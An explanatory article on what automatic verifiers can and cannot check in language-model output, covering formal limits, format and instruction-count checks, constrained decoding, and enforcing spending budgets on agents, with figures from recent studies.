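# Automatic checks on language-model output: what they can verify and which harms they miss

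## What a verifier decides and what it can see

A language model is a program that responds to text with text, and increasingly with actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. Companies that deploy one usually run its output through other programs before it reaches the user, for example to count the words or hold any payment over a limit. These checks can run on every output, while a human reviewer could read only a small sample. They work extremely well for some requirements, such as a word limit, which can be checked from the text alone. They work hardly at all for others, such as whether advice was good, because that depends mostly on what happens to someone after the check has run.

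A constraint is a requirement on a model's output or action that is either met or broken. A verifier, or checker, is a procedure that reads an output, plus any context it is given, and returns pass or fail. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, write it as a function V(x, y) with the value 0 or 1, where x is the problem and y is the proposed answer. The verdict can depend only on x and y, so a fact that is in neither can't change it.

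Check time is when the verifier must give its verdict, usually just before the output reaches someone or the action takes effect. A proxy is a measurable substitute for what one cares about, and the two can differ. For example, a 500-word limit is a proxy for a document that a busy person will read to the end.

### Two kinds of verifier, two kinds of error

A deterministic verifier is ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time on the same input. A learned judge is a model prompted or trained to assess outputs. Either kind can make a false acceptance (passing an output that breaks the requirement) or a false rejection (failing one that meets it).

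Checkers written as ordinary code often make these errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that a checker that compares strings may accept only one of "1/2" and "0.5", though they are the same number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes the same problem with units, because a rule-based checker accepts only the equivalences written into its rules. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of the correct answers and passed none of the wrong ones. A language model used as the checker failed 16.2% of the correct answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones.

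Gupta and Joshi found that whether a checker errs on the strict or the lenient side depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is code or a model. One learned judge in their survey passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of right ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, describes a deterministic checker that accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The cause was a relative tolerance. If the code forgives an error of one part in ten thousand, 10,001 passes for 10,000.

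### A memo with five requirements

Suppose a law firm uses a model to draft a memo for a client who is thinking of suing a supplier. The firm wants the memo to be under 500 words and in valid JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. The firm also wants it to cost less than $2 to produce, go only to approved addresses, cite only real cases, and serve the client.

The firm can check the format with a parser and a word counter, and the cost by adding up the charges for using the model. A program checks the addresses by comparing each recipient with the list before anything is sent. Computer scientists call the rule about recipients a safety property, which means that any violation happens at an identifiable point in the sequence of actions. The citations have to be looked up in a database of court decisions, since models sometimes invent cases. The firm can therefore have verdicts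 on all four requirements when the memo is delivered.

Whether the memo serves the client is harder to check. In federal civil cases, the median time from filing to trial was about 34 months in the year to June 30, 2026, according to U.S. Courts (2026). U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025) counts 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025, with a median duration of 15.6 months. Only 1,462 of them ended during trial, so for many memos no trial ever tests the advice. Even when one does, the result is only a proxy for the quality of the advice, because clients with good advice sometimes lose.

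### Four conditions for a dependable check

The four easy requirements have a good deal in common. An automatic check is dependable when:

1. someone can state the requirement as a yes-or-no rule;
2. the evidence that settles it exists at check time and reaches the verifier;
3. deciding costs less than the damage it prevents;
4. the violation belongs to this output, and not to a collection of outputs.

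"Serve the client" is not yet a rule, since two lawyers could apply it to the same memo and disagree. But making a rule precise doesn't guarantee that a program can apply it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite string. They prove that a flawless guard, one that stops everything the rule forbids and nothing it allows, is possible for decidable rules and for no others. A rule is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and always answers correctly whether a string breaks it. (One direction is almost immediate, because the guard would itself be such an algorithm.)

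A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a simple program can check for them by reading the text once. The rule "Never output a program that deletes files when run" is precise but undecidable. A program can run a calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it ends. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead their reader to do harm, but only for an idealized reader who carries out any instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say explicitly that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

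This result is less worrying in practice than it might seem. Real outputs have a maximum length, so the set of forbidden ones is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, even if no general method builds it. The theorem also counts strings regardless of how often they occur, so it sets no minimum for the average error in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend stating rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. That seems right for many everyday rules. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime checks for AI agents, even the test "contains PII" (personally identifying information) needs a judge that can err.

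The condition about evidence causes most of the trouble. Mason and Anand (2026) illustrate this in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* with the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world, Dr. Yamamoto ran the study and the model reports its conclusion. In another, there is no such person and the model makes up the same sentence. A supervisor who reads only the text sees the same thing in both worlds and can't tell them apart, however skilled they are. Adding a second judge who reads the first judge's report, and a third who reads the second's, doesn't help, since each works from what the previous one passed on. The supervisor needs evidence from outside the text, such as a database of publications. Asking the model how sure it is was misleading in their tests, because stated confidence was higher on fabrications than on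 true answers across four model families.

A verifier can lack evidence of harm for two reasons. Delayed harm happens after the check, as when the client follows the memo, sues, and loses the supplier's business a year later. A hidden harm or defect already exists at the time of the check, but nothing the verifier reads shows it. For example, the client's contract might forbid lawsuits and require arbitration for every dispute, but nobody uploaded the contract. The memo's text would be the same with or without that clause. Uploading the contract would expose the clause, but no upload could show the verifier what will happen next year.

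A limited budget can have the same effect as missing evidence. Mason and Anand give their supervisor a fixed budget for each check, and when a check would exceed it, the supervisor gets only the question and the answer. A simpler check may fit the budget but be a poor proxy. Their first method for grading answers matched strings and looked for signs of refusal, and it was right only 68.8% of the time, partly because it didn't count "not a real syndrome" as a denial.

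A check is worth paying for if it prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose one memo in fifty cites an invented case, a lookup catches nine in ten of these, and each one it misses costs the firm $5,000. The lookup then prevents 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90 of damage per memo, so it is worth running if its price and the cost of its false rejections total less than $90 per memo. Checking more answers usually brings diminishing returns. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, Mason and Anand measured 75.8% accuracy for four small open models with no verification. They then checked the answers that the models' internal probabilities marked as most doubtful. Checking 10% of answers raised accuracy to 81.7%, 20% to 86.7% and 30% to 90.2%, so each additional 10% added less.

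The remaining violations belong to a collection of outputs. If a law firm's assistant advises tenants in its memos to settle more often than landlords with equally strong cases, something is wrong, even though each memo might pass a careful review. Equal treatment is a property of a set of runs, called a hyperproperty, and one can judge it only by comparing several runs. A verifier that receives one memo at a time doesn't have the others it needs for that comparison.

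Even when the requirement itself can be checked, the checker can fail. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of reinforcement learning (training by reward), lists three conditions for reliable checking code. The code must run correctly, since a crash is not evidence of a bad output. Its acceptance conditions must capture the task. A test suite with gaps does not, because it checks only a proxy for the requirement, even if it seemed to check the requirement itself. Finally, the model being tested must be unable to tamper with the code.

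### Wei's account of easy verification

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known account of what makes a task easy to check. It starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to fill in but only moments to check. Other tasks take about as much work to verify as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the only way to check the sum is to add them again. Still others are harder to verify than to solve. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

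Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

From these he derives what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy made much the same argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025, contrasting traditional software, which automates what people can specify, with trained models, which automate what people can verify.

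Decent evidence suggests that tasks differ in the way Wei describes. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one, according to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025). Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks to measure how much accuracy improves when a model keeps generating answers until a model acting as judge accepts one. Mathematical and logical tasks gained the most. Models gained little from judging their own answers, whatever the task. The evidence for the law itself is weaker. Wei notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them, but he also says that benchmarks without those properties would have struggled to become popular.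 The popular benchmarks therefore include very few of the tasks that the law predicts AI will find hard.

Wei's list is about training, so it only partly fits the job of guarding outputs, where a check can accept or reject an output without ranking it. The "takes seconds" criterion also rules out both laborious checks and checks that have to wait for events, though the two need different remedies. Wei suggests doing the work beforehand, such as writing the answer key to a math contest or a good set of tests for a programming problem, so that each later check is trivial. That works because the answer already exists. The firm can buy a database of real cases in advance, but it can't get the judgment in its client's lawsuit until the court rules.

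### When the input does not settle what is acceptable

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) puts a sharper limit on verifiers. Majumdar measures how far a task's input determines its output as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the target output Y that knowing the input X removes. He divides any shortfall from 100% into two gaps. The resolvable gap comes from information that exists and that someone could supply, such as a relevant document. The subjective gap comes from context with no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or the cultural moment.

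Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither a resolvable nor a subjective gap, and he calls such tasks fully verifiable. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only a resolvable gap, so he calls them "ideally verifiable". Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective gap, and according to his Proposition 15, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on them.

The proof uses the fact that V(x, y) depends only on the input x and the output y, so fixing x also fixes the set of outputs the verifier accepts. If the set of outputs that are actually acceptable varies between readers, the fixed set is wrong for at least one of them. The error arises because the acceptable set depends on information the verifier doesn't receive. Having many acceptable outputs would not cause it, since a verifier can accept any number of them.

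The proposition needs slightly more than a subjective gap. Two editors might write different headlines for the same story and each be happy to print the other's. The target output then depends on the editor, so there is a subjective gap, but a verifier that accepts both headlines never errs. The argument works when the set of acceptable outputs varies from person to person, which is how Majumdar restates the condition after his proof. The two gaps are also harder to tell apart than their names suggest, because he counts a user's style preferences as resolvable, and many matters of taste become preferences once somebody asks about them.

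The proposition doesn't cover the client's lawsuit, because the outcome will have a definite value but doesn't have one yet. The main argument still applies, though. Suppose that, for a given memo and set of instructions, the advice turns out well in 70% of the ways the case could go. A verifier that has to return a single verdict will be wrong 30% of the time if it passes the memo, 70% if it fails it, and 50% if it tosses a coin. A better model or better code can't get the error below 30% while it reads only the memo and the instructions. The firm can look now for evidence that makes the outcome easier to predict, such as the supplier's contract or the judge's record in similar disputes, or it can wait until the case ends and check the memo then.

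## Formats, lengths and other countable instructions

A program can check a word limit or file format from the text alone, but someone first has to turn each instruction into code. Models often break even simple rules when they have to follow several at once.

### From a sentence to a program

Suppose the firm asks for exactly three paragraphs. A program can split the memo at blank lines, discard any empty pieces and check whether three remain. This takes a line or two of code, but the programmer has to decide what counts as a paragraph. Under this rule, a heading with a blank line under it counts as a paragraph, and two paragraphs separated by only a single line break count as one. The programmer can change the rule, but the partner who asked for three paragraphs probably never thought about the definition.

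A simple remedy is to put the definition in the instruction, so that the model and the checker use the same rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tells models that a word is anything between two spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. Sentences are harder to count, because a program that splits text at every period will find two in "Dr. Lee agreed."

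Checks like these became a standard way to test models after Zhou and colleagues published the benchmark IFEval in 2023. IFEval has code to check 25 types of instruction and usually gives a model no more than three instructions at a time. In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues showed that models had overfitted to those 25 types.

Ordinary requests mix countable requirements with others. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to sort them automatically. A language model turns each of 130,000 real user instructions into a list of yes-or-no questions. For "make a sentence with 'dense'", the questions are whether the text contains the word "dense" and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence. The model then writes a program for a question only if it is highly confident that a program can decide it exactly, as with the first question. A learned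 judge scores the response from 0 to 100 on every question. If a question also has a program, the system converts the program's result to 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score.

The judge is a useful backup because the sorting can go wrong. One user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one response began in Spanish and then broke up into fragments of several languages. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0. Presumably the code only looked for some sign of Spanish. The model that wrote it evidently overestimated how reliably a program could check whether text is in Spanish.

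In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort a prompt's requirements before any response is generated. A model reads only the prompt and picks out the explicit hard constraints, such as lengths, counts, and required or forbidden strings. It writes these in a restricted form, then compiles them into code. Requirements about meaning go to a judge, which marks each one as met, partly met or not met, and separately scores the whole response out of ten. On the precise-instruction part of RewardBench v2, a test of whether a scoring method prefers the better response, one model scored 34.4 as an unaided judge and 53.8 with the combined method. This was its largest gain in any category, though the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the code.

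Both systems average the code's result with the judge's. Averaging is reasonable for ranking responses or training on them, but it is a poor way to decide whether to release one. With equal weights in Weng and colleagues' formula, a response that fully satisfies the judge but breaks its only hard constraint scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 67%. A memo that the firm's software can't open is unusable whatever its score, so the firm should treat each hard constraint as a separate pass or fail.

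### Several rules at once

Vasileva's benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, measures how models perform as the number of rules increases. It gives a model a topic and between one and 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that code can check. Some are ordinary, such as a set number of paragraphs or a table with a set number of columns. Others are more like puzzles, such as avoiding a letter or starting the sentences in alphabetical order. The software that draws the rules discards impossible combinations, such as five sentences in three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. Vasileva ran 15 models on 4,527 prompts, for a total of 369,753 checks.

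The average share of individual rules that models followed fits a simple formula, where k is the number of rules in the prompt:

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each additional rule therefore lowers the pass rate to 92.2% of what it was. Vasileva fitted the formula on prompts with one to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to 12 rules were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight rules, the formula gives a pass rate of about 41%, but only 5.7% of responses followed all eight.

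Some gap of this kind is inevitable. If a model follows each of eight rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all eight about 66% of the time (0.95^8), so about a third of its responses break at least one rule. To follow all eight 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.4% of the time.

However, the same calculation with the benchmark's own average, 0.41 to the eighth power, gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. This is mainly because 41% is an average over very different models. With eight rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%. Raised to the eighth power, the first figure gives 17% and the second practically zero, so the two models would average almost 9%, whereas their pooled rate of 46% would give only 0.2%. Doing the calculation separately for all 15 models and averaging the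 results gives about 1.5%, which is still below the observed rate.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the prompts, since some have easier rules than others. In prompts with eight or more rules, models avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time but hit an exact character count only 4.5% of the time. Models have a decent chance of following every rule in a prompt where most rules are easy, and those prompts raise the average.

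Failures also come in clusters. A response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number, and a refusal can break nearly all the rules. Vasileva found only weak correlations between pairs of rules, averaging 0.067 on a scale where 1 means that two rules always fail together, but failures can be more concentrated in individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 42.1% of the rules across the benchmark and followed every rule in 39.4% of the prompts, so its failures must have been concentrated in the same responses. The likely cause is that more than half its responses lacked the markers meant to enclose the final answer, so the checker also read what the model had written while working on the problem.

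So the formula partly reflects the test conditions. More room for output alone raised the number of rules at which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below a 50% full-pass rate from three to five. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, fell below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. All 15 are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may well do better. The multiplication will apply to newer models too, but the 72% and the 0.922 could be out of date.

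Adding other rules reduced compliance most for rules about structure. Models followed the paragraph rule essentially every time when it was the only one, but only 40% of the time over the whole benchmark. Relative to their starting points, pass rates for structural rules fell about twice as fast as those for rules about which words or letters to use. Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan first didn't help. Models could handle one or two more rules when they were allowed to correct their answer or given five attempts. Five attempts helped less than independent tries would have, because models tended to repeat the same mistake.

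The checkers correctly failed every response to Vasileva's 444 impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". But when she audited the responses that had passed, she found that 82.4% of the passes on "exactly N code blocks" contained empty blocks, where the model had written the opening and closing symbols with nothing between them. Requiring some content in each block would easily fix this, but a list of failures would not have revealed the problem because these responses had all passed.

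### Blocking invalid output as the model writes

A developer can also prevent some violations before they happen. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the required format:

1. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields the output must have and the type of value that goes in each.
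2. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every valid output.
3. At each step, the software works out from the text so far which tokens the grammar permits next.
4. It masks all the others by setting their probability to zero, and the model chooses from those that remain.
5. The software updates its place in the grammar and repeats the process until the output is complete.

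Suppose a calendar program needs a field called "duration_minutes" that contains a whole number. Once the model has written the field's name and a colon, the grammar permits a digit but not a letter or a quotation mark. The model therefore can't write "half an hour", which the calendar program couldn't parse. It can still write either 30 or 180, because both are whole numbers.

Constraining a model's output to a schema usually adds little time. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested two tools on five small models. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and slowed most of the models by less than 4%. Outlines took several seconds on average, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that a JSON constraint made generation 1.05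 to 1.27 times slower on two models of about eight billion parameters.

In Chavan's tests on 14 tasks, both tools raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for every model. Without the tools, four of the five models produced valid outputs between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time. The content often improved as well. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Once the grammar ruled that out, they wrote the right numbers.

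Chavan also found mistakes that masking couldn't repair. One task called for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint. This output passed because the schema required at least one action, not both. Another model produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Valid outputs with the wrong content

Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the output with the correct one. On 5,000 tasks with ordinary written sources, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and only 48.6% of its answers had every value correct. The highest share of correct values for any model was 83.0% on these tasks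 and 23.7% on transcripts of meetings.

The scoring makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because an answer of "USA" is wrong if the key has "United States", and the right items in a different order lose marks. But many of the errors are real. In one meeting, the participants described a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", which a program that checks only the schema would accept.

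*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, asking six models to extract information from 35 PDF documents with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output, and none did for the company filings, which had the 369-field schema. The models got 72.9% of the fields right in their valid outputs, but only 4.6% overall when every field in an invalid output counts as wrong. The second figure is so low largely because the filings contain 84% of all the fields. On sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. This figure also understates accuracy, because a small difference in structure can fail a whole list of athletes even when most of their details are right.

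When a model can act, a wrong value may lead to a wrong action. Verma tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Without enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time, and about 55% of those calls were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. With Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised validity by 15.5 percentage points and correctness by 5.5. Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions fit, so the right response was to call nothing. Mistral-7B made a call in 54% of these cases.

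Enforcing a format can even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether the prompt just asked for the format or the format was enforced, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became an entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a length of 180 minutes.

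The table shows how results changed when developers enforced a schema instead of only describing it in the prompt. The tests define correct content differently, so figures in the last column can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Model | Valid outputs | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan, 14 short tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Verma, function calls | Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
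| Ray, calendar entries | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, meeting transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, PDF documents | six models | 51% → 37% | 4.6% → 3.0% |

Schema enforcement is designed to guarantee valid output, but it reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. The guarantee applies only if the provider's software accepts the schema. Each provider supports only part of the schema language, and all of them rejected the résumé schema. Valid résumé outputs fell from 26 to none, which accounts for most of the overall drop of 30. Enforcement helped in some cases, such as raising GPT-5.2's score on research papers from 6.2% to 51.0%. On the meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 produced about seven fewer valid records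 out of 115, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

The losses in accuracy are harder to explain. Verma used school mathematics problems to separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Asking made little difference, but enforcing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, though the two models are about the same size. Ray suggests that a small model may need room to write out its working, which a strict schema can take away. This fits his arithmetic problems, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% when the schema had space only for the answer. It fits the calendar entries less well, because the model wrote the same fields with no working in both conditions. Of the 104 entries that were wrong under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which looks more like a quirk of one model with one schema than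 a general loss of ability.

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and then putting the answer into the required format. His calendar test doesn't really show that this works, because his version of the method repackaged entries that were already 91.5% correct. The advice is still sensible where the model needs to reason first. Because the results vary so much, a developer should also compare the two approaches on the actual model and schema before choosing.

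A schema check can't catch Leo's 180-minute meeting because it reads only the calendar entry. A program that compared the entry with the user's request could detect that the user had asked for 30 minutes. The firm could likewise check every date and sum of money in a memo against the client's documents, using code where the values appear in a predictable form. When the right value has to be inferred from a long conversation, as with the target market, the firm needs a learned judge or a person to make the comparison.

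## Spending and token budgets

The law firm wants each memo to cost less than $2, so a program adds up the charges and compares the total with the cap. The check is hard to time because the price of a call to a model depends on how much the model writes, and nobody knows that until it stops.

Providers charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, makes a new call at each step and usually sends the whole history of the task with it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models fixing faults in real software, four times per task. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest run by the same model on the same task, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. The firm therefore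 can't work out the cost of a memo from the assignment alone. (The same arithmetic applies to money an agent pays to other people, though there the payee matters as well as the amount.)

### Checking after a call or before it

The simplest check runs after each call, adds that call's usage to the total, and stops the agent if the total has reached the cap. It prevents further calls, but it can't prevent the call that exceeds the budget. Ye and Tan (2026) used this kind of monitor on a team of three agents in *Agent Contracts*. In one trial, it stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens only after the agent had used 56,000.

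Checking a budget only after each call is still much better than not checking it at all. Ye and Tan describe a research system with no limits, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Any cap, even one checked after each call, would have ended that loop early.

The alternative is to reserve the most a call could cost before making it. *BOSS* (2026), a method for sampling several answers on a fixed budget, has the rule in tokens. The program makes a call only if

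C + tok(p) + L ≤ B

where C is the amount spent so far, tok(p) is the length of the prompt, L is the most the model may write, and B is the budget. The program can count the prompt in advance, and the provider cuts the model off at L, so the total can't exceed B.

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. The program reserves $0.12 for a call with a 20,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token output limit: $0.06 for input and $0.06 for output. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.075, and the program returns the other $0.045 to the budget.

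### A catalogue of overruns

Overruns are easy to find, though nobody knows how common they are. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the process that condenses its conversation history.

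The cases come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Khan selected agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) and either a budget setting or a fault report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. These are the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases where a developer acknowledged a gap in the software, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

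A second person labelled the reports independently. Agreement was high on whether a report was, for example, a fixed bug or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.44 for the cause of the problem, so the catalogue's breakdown by cause is only approximate. The higher figure doesn't directly support the count of 63 "confirmed" cases, because it measures agreement on the bug and request labels, and Khan decided which cases were confirmed in a separate grouping.

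The catalogue has no prevalence figure because Khan chose projects partly for having the problem, and nobody counted the agents that stayed within budget. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without the cost keywords and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. This suggests the problem is widespread across projects, but it doesn't show how often a given agent overspends.

Khan then tested several safeguards with a two-cent cap on one of the catalogued failures, an agent that keeps retrying a step. Five common setups went over the cap in all 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns, which only approximates spending, and the other two tracked spending but checked it after each call. Khan's own program, which reserves the estimated maximum cost before each call, never went over.

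### Two sub-agents and one balance

Reserving budget matters even more when an agent delegates work. Suppose the cap is $1.00 and an agent has spent $0.70. It starts two sub-agents that run at the same time. The program checks the balance for each, finds $0.30 both times, and lets each make a $0.25 call. Both checks were correct when they ran, but the total is now $1.20.

To prevent this, even a program that knows the price in advance has to compare it with the balance and deduct it in a single step, before anything else can read the balance. Then the first sub-agent's reservation leaves $0.05, the program refuses the second call, and the total is $0.95. For this reason, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, separates the preliminary check, which rejects a call that can't fit but sets nothing aside, from the reservation, which records the maximum before the call goes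 out.

Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents. In thousandths of a cent, each call cost 23 and the program's advance estimate was 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Separate thirds | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate thirds | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

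A lock makes the other sub-agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves its share. The unlocked counter went over the cap in all 30 runs. The other versions never did, nor did a fifth version that used a lock in a different programming language.

The 30 runs show how the fault works, but not how often it happens in practice. Khan built the test to trigger the fault and set the models' randomness to zero, so the runs were nearly identical. A separate test of 160 runs, most with some randomness, is better evidence that reservation works, since it produced no overspending and no wrongly refused calls.

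Khan's library also stops a program from compiling if it spends the same allowance twice, which protects programmers who forget the lock. A single agent needs no lock, and in that case a four-line counter using the same estimates worked just as well.

### What reservation costs and what it misses

In the third row of the table, the program refused all three calls because each sub-agent had only 20 to spend and needed to reserve 31. Two of the calls would have cost 46 together, which is under the cap of 60. More cautious estimates produce more of these false rejections.

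Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very large reservations must have pulled up the mean. In a live test with a five-cent cap, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending 4.04 cents. The tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more. The program refused them because it was reserving 5.6 times the cost of each task, or slightly more than one cent. An exact token count brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

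The guarantee also depends on the provider. Some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for it. Khan puts its length at 5 to 50 times that of the visible answer and reports that the ordinary output limit doesn't cap it. For these models, the provider's limit on reasoning has to be the main control.

The customer's program also cannot verify the charges it adds up. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out that the provider is the only source of usage figures and has a financial reason to overstate them. Understated figures are the greater threat to a cap, because the program keeps approving calls after the budget has been spent. Usage can be understated by accident. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage data in one agent framework.

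Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported half the true cost, and 666 exceeded the spending cap. When the provider reported a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138% of the cap. Comparing the running total with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23%. The program never received the missing charges, so more careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

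The code that enforces a budget can itself be wrong. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that controls what agents may do and spend. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with ten tool calls left could give another agent minus five and end up with 10 − (−5) = 15. The software that ran the agents also failed to stop when a dollar budget ran out. These faults could allow spending that the library's own rules forbade, and Sikaroudi fixed both in the next version.

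### Telling the agent about its budget

A developer could instead tell the agent what it may spend. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 765 tasks that required paid tools. Each task had a budget of 50 units, and the tools had random prices between 5 and 50, so the budget covered about two calls at the average price. Without any cost information, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 65.5% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 75.3%. When the prompt gave the prices and the running total, the figures fell to 32.8% and 12.4%, which is a large improvement but not a reliable limit.

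Code that blocked calls that would exceed the budget eliminated the violations. It also raised the share of tasks counted as solved, because Liu and colleagues treat any answer that goes over budget as a failure. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 30.9% to 44.9% under a simple method that abandons any approach that would exceed the budget.

Enforcing a budget can leave solvable tasks undone. That method solved only 54.7% of the tasks that a broad search had shown to be solvable within the budget, though some of the shortfall reflects the model's ability. A planner that simulates the remaining steps before it approves a purchase solved 77.8%, but it used 1.7 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information, and the tool budget didn't count those tokens.

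Ye and Tan compared limited and unlimited agents on 70 programming problems. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the others. The difference of five problems could easily be chance. These results can't be attributed to the token cap alone, because the limited agents had at most three rounds of revision and the others had six.

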